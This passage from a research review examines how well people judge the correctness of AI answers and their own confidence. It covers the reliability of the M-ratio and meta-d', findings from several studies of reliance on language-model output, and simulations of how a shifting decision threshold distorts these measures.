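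The M-ratio's instability at small values of d' shows up in real data. Guggenmos found that even among people with at least 400 trials and a d' above 0.5, 2.4% had negative M-ratios and 4% had M-ratios above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, 10% were above 1.5. Taking the logarithm of the M-ratio removed its relationship with d' in the main analysis. Fleming's hierarchical method made the relationship stronger, with a fall of 0.19 per unit of d', which is a reason to be cautious about using it to compare groups that differ in accuracy.

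Higher confidence has a smaller effect on the M-ratio, but it could matter for AI-generated claims. In *Examining the robustness of the relationship between metacognitive efficiency and metacognitive bias*, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2021) turned a four-point confidence scale into a three-point one in two ways. In one task, mean confidence was 2.05 when they merged the bottom two ratings and 2.55 when they merged the top two. The people and their verdicts were the same in both versions, but the M-ratio was higher in the version with higher confidence. This happened in all three tasks analysed, with a Cohen's d between 0.14 and 0.31. So if readers of one chatbot's answers give higher confidence ratings than readers of another's, a slightly higher M-ratio doesn't establish that they are better at recognizing their mistakes.

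Rahnev also found little effect of a leaning towards one answer, though in only ten people.

### How many judgements does a score need?

Rahnev calculated each person's score separately from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials and correlated the two. The average correlation across the 17 measures was 0.42 with 50 trials, 0.86 with 100, 0.95 with 200 and 0.97 with 400. Fifty claims are therefore too few to measure an individual reader reliably, and using more than 200 raises the correlation only slightly.

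Guggenmos found less encouraging results across many experiments. The same kind of correlation for the M-ratio was no higher than about 0.6 with fewer than 400 trials, and about 0.7 with 400 to 600. Rahnev suggests the correlations were lower because many of those experiments mixed different conditions, whereas the newer analysis took one condition at a time. A test made up of varied claims is probably closer to the mixed-condition experiments.

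Agreement between days was much worse. The one suitable dataset had 70 people who completed six days of testing. Rahnev measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everybody's scores are the same each time. For the M-ratio, it was 0.16 with 50 trials, 0.23 with 100, 0.29 with 200 and only 0.42 with 400. People's average confidence was much more stable, with a correlation above 0.86 even with 50 trials.

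The raw measures in the table agree better from day to day than the M-ratio does, perhaps mainly because people stay about equally good at the task. These measures depend heavily on d', which had a reliability of 0.84 with 400 trials. The M-ratio removes most of that dependence. Its remaining variation between days could reflect real changes in people's metacognition, which would explain why M-ratios from alternate trials agree much better than those from different days.

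These figures matter most when using the M-ratio to rank individuals, for example to choose staff to check AI-written reports, because someone who scores highest in one session might well be average in the next. They matter much less when comparing the same readers under two conditions, which requires precision rather than a stable ranking. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for such comparisons, and ideally 400 for research on differences between people. If each claim takes half a minute to read and rate, 400 claims take more than three hours.

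When people report their confidence may also matter. In Guggenmos's analysis of studies with at least 400 trials, the average correlation for the M-ratio was 0.83 when people gave their choice and confidence in a single response, and 0.51 when they gave their confidence afterwards. The single true-to-false rating scale described earlier may therefore have an advantage, despite its uncertain midpoint. But these were different studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

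### Easy and hard claims in the same test

Mixing easy and hard items raises metacognitive scores. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, explain why with an extreme case. If half the pictures in an experiment are invisible and the other half are perfectly clear, people get 75% right overall, and anyone can give low confidence to the invisible pictures and high confidence to the clear ones. If every picture were equally faint and people still got 75% right, they would find it much harder to tell their right responses from their wrong ones.

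Rahnev and Fleming then looked for the effect in data from 31 people, who had judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. A computer kept adjusting the contrast so that everybody got about 71% right. They calculated each person's scores from all 500 trials, and again from only the trials at that person's most common contrast. d' did not differ significantly, but meta-d' was 0.238 higher and M-ratio was 0.178 higher when all the trials were included. Phi, the M-difference and the area under the type 2 curve were also higher. The increase was larger for people whose trials varied more in contrast.

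Those pictures differed only modestly in difficulty. Claims can differ far more, and readers often know which subjects they are weak on. Suppose a reader judges 200 claims about her own profession and 200 about an unfamiliar branch of medicine, with her mistakes spread evenly between true and false claims. She is highly confident about everything in her profession and unconfident about everything in medicine:

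| Subject | Confidence | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her profession | High | 190 | 10 |
| Medicine | Low | 110 | 90 |

She gives every claim within a subject the same confidence rating, so her confidence can't help identify her mistakes there, and her meta-d' is zero when each subject is analyzed separately. Pooling the 400 claims gives a d' of 1.35 and a meta-d' of about 2.45. A researcher could easily mistake the resulting M-ratio of 1.8 for evidence of extraordinary insight.

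Rahnev and Fleming would say that this score reflects the mixture of items more than the person, and they advise analysing each level of difficulty separately and then averaging. That is the right approach for finding out whether a reader can judge the quality of her own reasoning about a claim. But knowing that she is weak on medicine is very useful for deciding what to look up, since she is right 95% of the time when she is confident and 55% of the time when she isn't. The mixture of items becomes a problem when researchers compare scores, because a group that reads only medical claims could have a far lower M-ratio even with exactly the same habits.

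### Hasty verdicts

Signal detection theory doesn't account for how long people think before giving a verdict. Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022), in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, model a decision as evidence that builds up over time until it reaches a boundary. A cautious person sets the boundary further away, and so takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. Someone in a hurry makes more mistakes, but many of them are easy to spot a moment later, so her confidence separates right responses from wrong ones well.

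They tested this with 32 people who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. People took 650 milliseconds and got 76.2% right when told to be fast, compared with 832 milliseconds and 78.8% when told to be accurate. The average M-ratio was 0.74 with the speed instruction and 0.51 with the accuracy instruction (p = 0.029). In four further datasets, with 430 people and no instructions about speed, those with more distant boundaries again tended to have lower M-ratios, although one dataset showed no such relationship on its own.

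Similarly, a hasty reader of AI answers could get a higher M-ratio than a careful one. A reader who skims a long answer and calls it true may realize, when rating her confidence, that she skipped the part with the figures. A careful reader has already read that part, so her remaining mistakes are harder to notice.

Desender and colleagues propose an alternative, the v-ratio, which compares how fast useful evidence builds up after the decision with how fast it built up before. The v-ratio did not differ significantly between the fast and the accurate conditions. But it requires precise timing of both responses, and the model behind it was made for decisions that take about a second. It is unclear whether it suits a reader who spends a minute going back and forth over a paragraph.

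### Does confidence work the way the model says?

Calculating meta-d' assumes that a person's confidence comes from a separate sample of normally distributed evidence, cut off at the criterion so that it never contradicts the verdict. Rausch, in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, compared this model with ten others across 13 experiments. In every experiment, at least one of the others fitted people's ratings better. Rausch concludes that researchers' widespread reliance on the M-ratio is "misplaced".

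Poor fit alone might not make a meta-d' score unusable. The more serious problem is that if confidence doesn't arise the way the model assumes, the M-ratio can vary with d', the discrimination criterion or the confidence criteria even when there is no difference in metacognition. Rausch and colleagues showed this in simulations published in 2023.

Two readers with the same information about their mistakes can get different M-ratios if one says "very confident" more readily than the other. Suppose both have a d' of 1, and each bases her confidence on a second impression of the claim, which is independent of the one behind her verdict and has a d' of only 0.5. This is one of the alternative models that Rausch tested, and it gave the best fit in an experiment on judging the length of lines. One reader says "very confident" whenever the second impression favours her verdict at all, which happens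 for 54% of claims. The other says it only when that impression lies at least one standard deviation on her verdict's side of the midpoint, which happens for 19%. The standard analysis gives the first reader an M-ratio of 0.84 and the other 0.72. Xue and colleagues also found that higher confidence went with a higher M-ratio.

Rausch's comparison didn't produce a single replacement, because the best model depended on the task. In the best models for dot motion and faint patterns, people combined evidence about the answer with evidence about how clearly they had seen the picture. A reader of AI answers might similarly combine how true a claim seems with how much she knows about the subject. For judging which display had more dots, the best model used only the evidence behind the decision. None of the 13 experiments involved claims, so we don't know which model would fit readers' confidence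 in them.

### Which measure for which question?

Rahnev accepts many of the criticisms but still recommends the M-ratio as the default. Meta-noise and the ratio versions of gamma and phi did about as well, and each of the other measures was clearly worse in at least one respect. These results are a good reason not to replace the M-ratio with another of these measures, but they don't answer Rausch's objection, which is to the model and applies however well the M-ratio compares with the others.

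The area under the type 2 curve is the most natural measure of how useful readers' confidence is for deciding which verdicts to check, though meta-d' would also work. The area under the curve needs no model of how confidence arises. It depends on difficulty, but that is no drawback here, because a reader's confidence is more useful when she knows the subject.

When groups differ in accuracy, the M-ratio is better for comparing how well they use their evidence. If they also differ in how confident they are, the analysis is worth repeating with the ratio version of the area or of gamma, since higher confidence had almost no effect on either (Cohen's d of 0.09 and 0.001). Rahnev suggests meta-noise as a further check.

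When claims vary widely in difficulty, researchers can calculate separate scores for each difficulty level if each level has enough claims. When there are too few claims for this, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty have an advantage, because their models can include several difficulty levels and still produce a single score per person. But neither can represent a reader whose confidence is better informed than her verdict.

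For claims so hard that d' is close to zero, Rahnev advises using both a raw measure and a difference measure instead of a ratio. Easier claims raise raw measures and lower difference measures, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a result that appears in both.

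## How well do people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones?

On subjects they don't know well, people are only slightly better than chance at telling a language model's correct answers from its incorrect ones (type 1 performance). It is less clear whether they know which of their judgements to trust, because most of the studies below measured accuracy, average confidence or calibration instead.

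### Rating a model's answers

In the most direct test, Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions, each with an AI model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its internal probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions.

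These are the results for the 122 participants who read the explanations that the models gave by default:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| Area under the curve, model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Area under the curve, participants' ratings | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Calibration error, model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
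| Calibration error, participants' ratings | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The area is again the chance that a correct answer has a higher rating than an incorrect one. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted the ratings into bands and compared each band's average rating with its share of correct answers. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more ratings.

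Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the two areas the discrimination gap, and the difference between the two calibration errors the calibration gap. One gap can be small while the other is large. With GPT-4o mini, participants were almost as well calibrated as the model, but the discrimination gap was larger than with the other two models. Participants' ratings were about right on average but were a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

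Under the signal detection model, an area under the ROC curve of 0.59 or 0.60 corresponds to a d' between 0.3 and 0.4. If half the answers were correct, a person with that d' and a criterion at the midpoint would judge 56% or 57% of them correctly.

The areas measure type 1 performance, but they also limit what a type 2 analysis could find. An ideal observer with a d' of 0.33 has a type 2 area of only about 0.55, so even readers who used all their evidence could barely have told which of their verdicts were more likely to be wrong.

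The calibration errors may partly reflect the choice of questions, which the researchers selected to cover every level of model confidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant who knew the first figure and rated every answer at 85% would have been perfectly calibrated on the full sample and 22 points overconfident in the experiment. Giving every answer the same rating produces an area under the curve of 0.5 on both sets, so the choice of questions is a weaker explanation for the poor discrimination.

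The scoring of ties might explain part of the discrimination gap. The paper describes the area as a Mann–Whitney statistic, which normally counts a tie as half, but the printed formula gives ties no credit. If the analysis followed that formula, it would have underestimated the participants' areas, because people repeat round numbers such as 80%. It would have had little effect on the model's area, because a model's probabilities rarely tie.

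Participants also lacked the knowledge to catch mistakes. After rating each of the AI's multiple-choice answers, they gave their own, which matched the AI's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. People who thought they knew a topic well were not reliably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers about it (0.60 against 0.58). Experts might do much better, but these data can't show whether they would.

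All three models are now old. Newer ones would get many more of these questions right, and it's hard to say whether their remaining mistakes would be easier or harder to notice.

### Longer explanations

For the other 179 participants, the researchers varied how sure the model said it was of its answer (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

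Participants gave higher confidence ratings to answers with short explanations than to answers with none, and higher ratings still to answers with long ones. But they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the explanations were longer. The average area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The data were about four times as probable if length had no effect on this measure as if it had an effect.

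Participants were therefore more likely to believe longer answers, whether or not they were correct. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants processed the text shallowly and took length as a cue to accuracy. They may instead have read every word but been unable to evaluate the content. An explanation that misapplies the conservation of momentum sounds much like one that applies it properly, unless the reader knows some physics.

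### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In the Steyvers experiments, longer explanations raised people's ratings. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect on people's decisions, and also tested links to sources. Its 308 participants saw answers to factual questions, each with two possible answers, attributed to a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had ChatGPT explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong one was, and took links from the AI search engine Perplexity. Each participant saw correct and incorrect answers with an explanation, with sources, with both and with neither. For each question, they then gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

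The study reports how often people agreed with Theta. If agreeing counts as a verdict of "true", the usual formulas give a d' and a criterion for each type of response:

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d' | c | Mean confidence, Theta right | Mean confidence, Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 4.55 | 4.92 |
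| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 5.83 | 5.61 |

The negative values of d' mean that people believed wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible from the start. The results therefore don't show that people are worse than chance at judging AI answers in general, but comparisons between the rows are fair because the questions were the same.

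Explanations mainly made people more likely to agree with an answer. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by almost 5, and the criterion moved further toward agreement, from −0.61 to −0.86. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which improved discrimination (d') from below zero to 0.15, still a very low level. Surprisingly, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source link.

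Mean confidence was higher when an explanation or sources were added, even when Theta was wrong. With an explanation and no sources, people who saw a wrong answer were right 17% of the time and had a mean confidence of 5.47. Those who saw a right answer were right 78% of the time and had a mean confidence of 5.26. These averages combine right and wrong verdicts within each condition, so they aren't a type 2 measure, but they would be hard to get from people whose confidence separated their right verdicts from their wrong ones well.

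Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave readers a way to catch the error. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83% of the time when it didn't. So at least some people weren't judging the explanations by length alone. But the researchers didn't control which questions had contradictions, and those three may have been easier for other reasons.

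### When the AI says how sure it is

A model's own confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than readers could, so conveying that confidence to readers might help them. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect using the experiment with varied wording. They kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as those where "I am not sure" went with a low probability. In those ratings, the area under the curve was 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o mini, up from about 0.6 with default explanations. Calibration error fell to 0.15, 0.23 and 0.11, respectively.

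Nobody in the study used an AI that matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs for "not sure" and "sure" that gave the best results in the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new readers. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the area for GPT-3.5 was 0.65. The improvement did reappear, however, when 81 more people read explanations that the models had reworded to be less formulaic.

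The improvement came from the model and doesn't mean that people became better at evaluating explanations. They believed "I am sure" more than "I am not sure", which helped when the phrase was informative. Across the whole experiment, where the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence, the areas were 0.54 to 0.57.

Better discrimination also didn't lead to better answers. Participants who had good reason to doubt an answer still didn't know the right one, and they had no way to look it up during the experiment.

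*Beyond Accuracy* tested the value of an AI's stated confidence more directly, in a task where people had some knowledge of their own. In each of 100 trials, 110 participants watched dots in four colours move down a screen and chose the most common colour. They then saw an AI's choice and its confidence, and could change their answer before learning the correct one. The AI's confidence was more informative for some participants than for others. The area under the curve here is a type 2 figure for the AI, because it describes how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

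The paper also derives how well an ideal decision-maker would do. She should take the AI's answer whenever the AI, at its stated confidence, is more likely to be right than she is. If her accuracy is h, the AI's accuracy is a, and s is the distance in standard deviations between the AI's confidence on right and wrong answers, then her final accuracy is

h[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + s)] + a[1 − Φ(r)], where r = [logit(h) − logit(a)]/s − s/2

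and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The first term covers the trials on which she keeps her own answer and the second those on which she takes the AI's. Participants were right 55% of the time before they saw the AI's choice. The last column below applies the formula to somebody with that accuracy on every trial:

| AI's accuracy | Area for AI's confidence | Participants' final accuracy | Ideal final accuracy |
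|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% | 77% |

Participants came close to the ideal. They also did better with an AI that was right 55% of the time and whose confidence indicated when it was wrong than with one that was right 66% of the time but whose confidence was uninformative. Unlike chatbot users, though, they saw the AI's confidence as a number and got feedback on every trial, so they could learn how reliable that number was. The experiment measured the accuracy of their final choices, but not whether their own confidence tracked that accuracy.

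### Confidence in one's own answers after AI help

People often use an AI's answer to produce one of their own, and they may not know how good the result is. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test with the help of AI. They scored about 3 points higher with AI but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. A second study with 452 people had similar results.

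People who do badly on a test usually overestimate their scores more than people who do well, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that this effect disappeared when people used AI, and that those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Aalto University's news item about the research, stopping after a single prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than people realize.

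Overestimating a total score is a failure of calibration. Someone who expects 17 right answers and gets 13 may still be able to identify the four or five answers she is least sure of, which would give her a chance to fix them.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the largest effects on confidence. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always answer "I don't know". The researchers picked details that the AI would almost always get wrong. In the first experiment, people said they didn't know 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

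One of the experiments also measured confidence. Without AI, participants were right 28% of the time and their mean confidence was 29.6. With AI, they were right 10% of the time and their mean confidence was 75.9. In another condition, participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. This incentive made them consult the AI slightly less often and raised their accuracy with AI to 17%, but their mean confidence hardly changed, at 73.5. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave, also from 2026, in which people who consulted a faulty AI also became less accurate and more confident.

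These participants were overconfident, but the experiment can't show how well they tell right AI answers from wrong ones, because almost none of the answers were right. Trusting an AI is often reasonable, and the participants had no warning that the questions were traps. The researchers found that newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash) were often correct on all but the hardest question, so a person who generally trusts current AI would have done quite well outside the experiment.

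It is also unclear why people stopped saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower how sure people need to be before they answer. But perhaps that threshold stayed the same, and people took a fluent answer as good evidence. For example, someone who always answers when she feels at least 60% sure would stop declining if the AI's answer made her feel 75% sure. Refusal rates and average confidence are consistent with both explanations.

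A fifth of the way between these tasks and everyday work lies event planning, where no answer is simply right or wrong.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a staff retreat and a camping trip. For each event, they offered a plan written by GPT-4, from which they had secretly removed an important step. People requested this advice 81% of the time, and more than half of the plans they then made were over 80% similar to it. The missing step appeared in 15% of plans made with the advice and 30% of plans made without it.

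People who took the AI's advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for those who declined it. Among those who took it, people who had been more confident beforehand produced slightly less complete plans. Colombatto and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI disrupts metacognition, but confident planners also copied less of the AI's very detailed plan, which is a simpler explanation for why they covered fewer steps. There is no good evidence that people who declined the advice had better insight, because their confidence may well have been unrelated to how complete their plans were.

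Those participants chose whether to see the advice. In a second study, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received it, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. This is good evidence that advice increases confidence. It isn't a type 2 result, because plans aren't right or wrong and the analysis of their quality used confidence measured before the task.

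A type 2 measure does appear in research on what happens after the AI is taken away. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic, most of them with an AI assistant, then take a six-question test without it. Some saw comments on how they had been using the assistant, some earned fewer points if they asked it for more help, and some had both. Participants rated their confidence after each test question, and the researchers calculated a type 2 area for each person, following Fernandes and colleagues:

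| Practice condition | Type 2 area | People included |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.75 | 82 |
| AI only | 0.70 | 74 |
| AI with comments | 0.75 | 80 |
| AI with reduced points | 0.76 | 90 |
| AI with both | 0.72 | 75 |

The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.66), but that is weak evidence that practising with AI does no harm. The area was 0.05 lower for AI-only practice than for practice without AI, with a 95% interval from about 0.14 lower to 0.04 higher. A person with five right answers and one wrong one provides only five pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. The analysis also excluded 303 people who got everything right or everything wrong, because calculating the area requires both right and wrong answers.

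The problems took one to three arithmetic steps, and mixing difficulties tends to raise type 2 scores, so it would be unwise to compare these areas with those from other tasks. Because people rated their confidence only in the unaided test, the figures don't show how well they could judge answers they had produced with the AI's help.

Unlike the people in the Fernandes study, these participants underestimated themselves. Before the test, they predicted on average 0.5 to 0.9 fewer right answers than they got. So using AI doesn't always make people overestimate their performance, at least when they know they will have to work alone.

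### Are people better at judging news?

Dobbs and colleagues provide the best comparison with claims written by people. Their participants had an average d' of 1.82 for telling true headlines from false ones, which corresponds to a type 1 area of about 0.90. The average M-ratio was 0.86, so people's confidence reflected most of the evidence behind their verdicts. Dobbs and colleagues also cite a study of statements about COVID-19 that found the same average M-ratio.

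AI authorship may explain little of the large difference between the area for headlines and the 0.59 or 0.60 for AI answers. The headlines covered the previous year's news, which many participants would have heard about. Steyvers and colleagues used exam questions that are hard for anyone without training, and Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. A headline also comes without a paragraph arguing that it is true. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would need to give people human-written and AI-written versions of the same claims.

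Dobbs and colleagues also found that the M-ratio can make the least accurate people appear to have the most insight because of chance. The least accurate quarter of participants had higher M-ratios than the most accurate quarter, but the difference disappeared when the researchers sorted people by their d' on half the headlines and calculated M-ratios from the other half. The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d', so someone whose d' is low partly through bad luck automatically gets a high M-ratio. This could mislead anyone who applied the M-ratio to AI answers. If those answers were as hard to judge as the ones in the Steyvers experiments, luck would make up a much larger part of each person's d' than it did with the headlines.

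### Which results can be compared?

The studies share a vocabulary of confidence and accuracy, but they measured different things:

| Study | What people judged | What the results measure | Items per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | The AI's answer | Type 1 discrimination and calibration | 40 |
| Kim and colleagues | Their own answer after seeing the AI's | Agreement, accuracy and mean confidence | 8 |
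| *Beyond Accuracy* | Their own choice after seeing the AI's | Accuracy | 100 |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Their own AI-assisted work | Mainly calibration of the total score | 20 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Their own answer, with or without AI | Refusals, accuracy and mean confidence | 6 |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Their own plan and the AI's advice | Confidence and its relation to quality | 4 |
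| Maier and colleagues | Their own unaided answers | Type 2 sensitivity | 6 |
| Dobbs and colleagues | News headlines | d' and M-ratio | 140 |

The area of 0.59 from Steyvers and colleagues measures how well people could tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The areas of 0.70 to 0.76 from Maier and colleagues measure a different ability: how well people could tell their own right sums from their wrong ones.

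The findings are most consistent on average confidence, which rose when explanations were longer, when answers came with explanations or sources, when people could consult an AI that was nearly always wrong, and when researchers assigned advice at random. This is a change in metacognitive bias. Metacognitive sensitivity, or how well people's confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, could have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

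None of the figures above for AI answers is a meta-d' or an M-ratio, but some of the existing data could be used to estimate one. The ratings that Steyvers and colleagues collected are public, and splitting the scale at 50 would turn each rating into a verdict and a confidence level. There are about 4,900 ratings for answers with default explanations, enough to attempt a group estimate with Fleming's hierarchical method, though 40 per person is too few for individual scores. The bigger problem is that participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and M-ratios are unstable when d' is that small. A convincing estimate would probably need claims that readers can judge better.

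## What happens when the threshold for saying "true" does not stay put?

Easier claims would make the M-ratio more stable, but d' and meta-d' would still depend on the reader applying one standard to every claim. If she rates her confidence on four levels, the model has seven thresholds: the criterion for saying "true", three confidence criteria above it and three below. When a researcher pools 200 claims, all seven thresholds must stay fixed across all of them, though they can differ between readers.

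A reader is unlikely to keep the same threshold for every claim. Her threshold may depend on the claim's subject or on how persuasive the answer is, and she may become stricter after catching an error or more lenient as she tires. Psychologists call this variation from item to item criterion noise. It can lower the M-ratio, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on which thresholds move.

The calculations below all use a reader with a true d' of 1.5, and half the claims she judges are true. Her evidence is centred at 0.75 for true claims and −0.75 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. Her criterion averages 0, the midpoint.

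### When all the thresholds move together

Suppose her criterion for saying "true" on each claim is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and is unrelated to the evidence or to whether the claim is true. Her confidence criteria stay at fixed distances from it. When she is stricter about saying "true", she therefore also needs more evidence for a claim to be very confident that it is true, and less evidence against it to be very confident that it is false.

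She says "true" when the evidence x exceeds the criterion c, or in other words when x − c is above zero. On average, x − c is still 0.75 for true claims and −0.75 for false ones. But x and c vary independently, so their variances add up to 1 + s². The two bell curves for x − c are still 1.5 apart, but each now has a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). Measured in standard deviations, the distance is therefore

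estimated d' = d' / √(1 + s²)

If s is 0.75, the standard deviation is √1.5625, or 1.25, and the estimate is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. Small movements matter much less:

| Standard deviation of the criterion | Estimated d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 77.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.46 | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 74.9% |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 72.6% |
| 1 | 1.06 | 70.2% |

Meta-d' falls by the same amount as d'. Her verdict and her confidence both depend on x − c, the evidence minus the current criterion, which is normally distributed, as it would be for an ideal observer with a d' of 1.2. If she reports high confidence whenever x is more than 1 from c, she does so for 58% of her right verdicts and 29% of her wrong ones, as that observer would. So her meta-d' is 1.2 and her M-ratio is 1.

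The M-ratio therefore describes her metacognition fairly, while d' can be misread. Her d' of 1.2 correctly describes how well her verdicts separate true claims from false ones, because she does make more mistakes than she would with a steady criterion, but it underestimates the evidence she has. A researcher who found a d' of 1.5 for encyclopedia-style answers and 1.2 for chatty ones might conclude that the chatty answers were harder to evaluate, when the only difference was that readers judged them by a less consistent standard.

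### When only the confidence criteria move

Suppose her criterion for saying "true" stays at 0, but her threshold for reporting high confidence changes. For half the claims, she reports high confidence when the evidence is more than 0.5 from the midpoint, and for the other half only when it is more than 1.5 away. Her verdicts don't change, so d' is still 1.5. She reports high confidence in 53% of her right verdicts and 26% of her wrong ones. An ideal observer would need a d' of only 1.15 to produce those rates, so her M-ratio is 0.77.

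In this case, the M-ratio correctly indicates that her ratings contain less information than her verdicts. But the loss comes from how she uses the rating scale, and she may know exactly how strong her evidence is each time.

Meta-noise is an estimate of this kind of variation. Its model assumes that the distance between a confidence criterion and the verdict criterion is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the distance follows a normal distribution. Under this assumption, a confidence criterion can never cross to the wrong side of the verdict criterion, and it varies more the further away it is. For example, if the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, a criterion typically 1 away lies between 0.61 and 1.65 away about two thirds of the time, and one typically 2 away lies between 1.21 and 3.30 away.

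This noise may affect any threshold far from the neutral point, even one unrelated to confidence. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 people which of two squares contained more dots. In one condition, people also reported high or low confidence. In the others, they gave only a verdict, but a cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be correct or would earn three times as many points. Someone told to expect "left" needs strong evidence to say "right", much as they would to say "right" with high confidence.

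The researchers compared d' at each of these shifted thresholds with d' at the neutral one. For the confidence condition, they counted only high-confidence "right" responses as "right", and then did the same for "left". If thresholds are steady and the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread, d' should be the same at every threshold. In all five conditions, d' was lower at the shifted thresholds. The 95% interval for the drop ran from 0.32 to 0.43 for confidence and from 0.03 to 0.19 for reward cues shown after the dots, which had the smallest effect.

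People also moved their thresholds furthest in the confidence condition. Once Zheng and colleagues accounted for this with the lognormal model, noise did not differ significantly between any two conditions. Individual estimates were imprecise, because each person completed only 100 to 150 trials per condition. Similar amounts of noise also need not have the same cause. Still, the result is a reason to expect that telling readers of AI answers to say "true" only when they are nearly certain would lower their measured d' as well as change their criterion.

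### When only the criterion for the verdict moves

An M-ratio above 1 is possible when the criterion for saying "true" moves but the confidence criteria don't. Suppose the reader reports high confidence in "true" whenever the evidence is above 1, and in "false" whenever it is below −1. Her criterion for the verdict is above the midpoint for half the claims and equally far below it for the rest:

| Positions of the verdict criterion | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio |
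|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| −0.25 or 0.25 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.06 |
| −0.5 or 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| −0.75 or 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.87 | 1.63 |

In the last row, the moving criterion changes her verdict only on claims with evidence between −0.75 and 0.75. She always has low confidence in those verdicts, so none of the extra mistakes are highly confident ones. The share of her wrong verdicts that she is highly confident about therefore falls from 18% to 14%, which makes her look better at noticing errors. Meta-d' also rises above her true d' of 1.5, though she has no more evidence than before.

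Here the reader's confidence measures how true or false the claim seems, regardless of the criterion she used for her verdict, whereas in the case where everything moves together it measures the distance from that criterion. She might, for example, accept some doubtful claims on a whim but still report that she is unsure of them. Her high M-ratio would then be a sign of inconsistent verdicts as much as of good insight.

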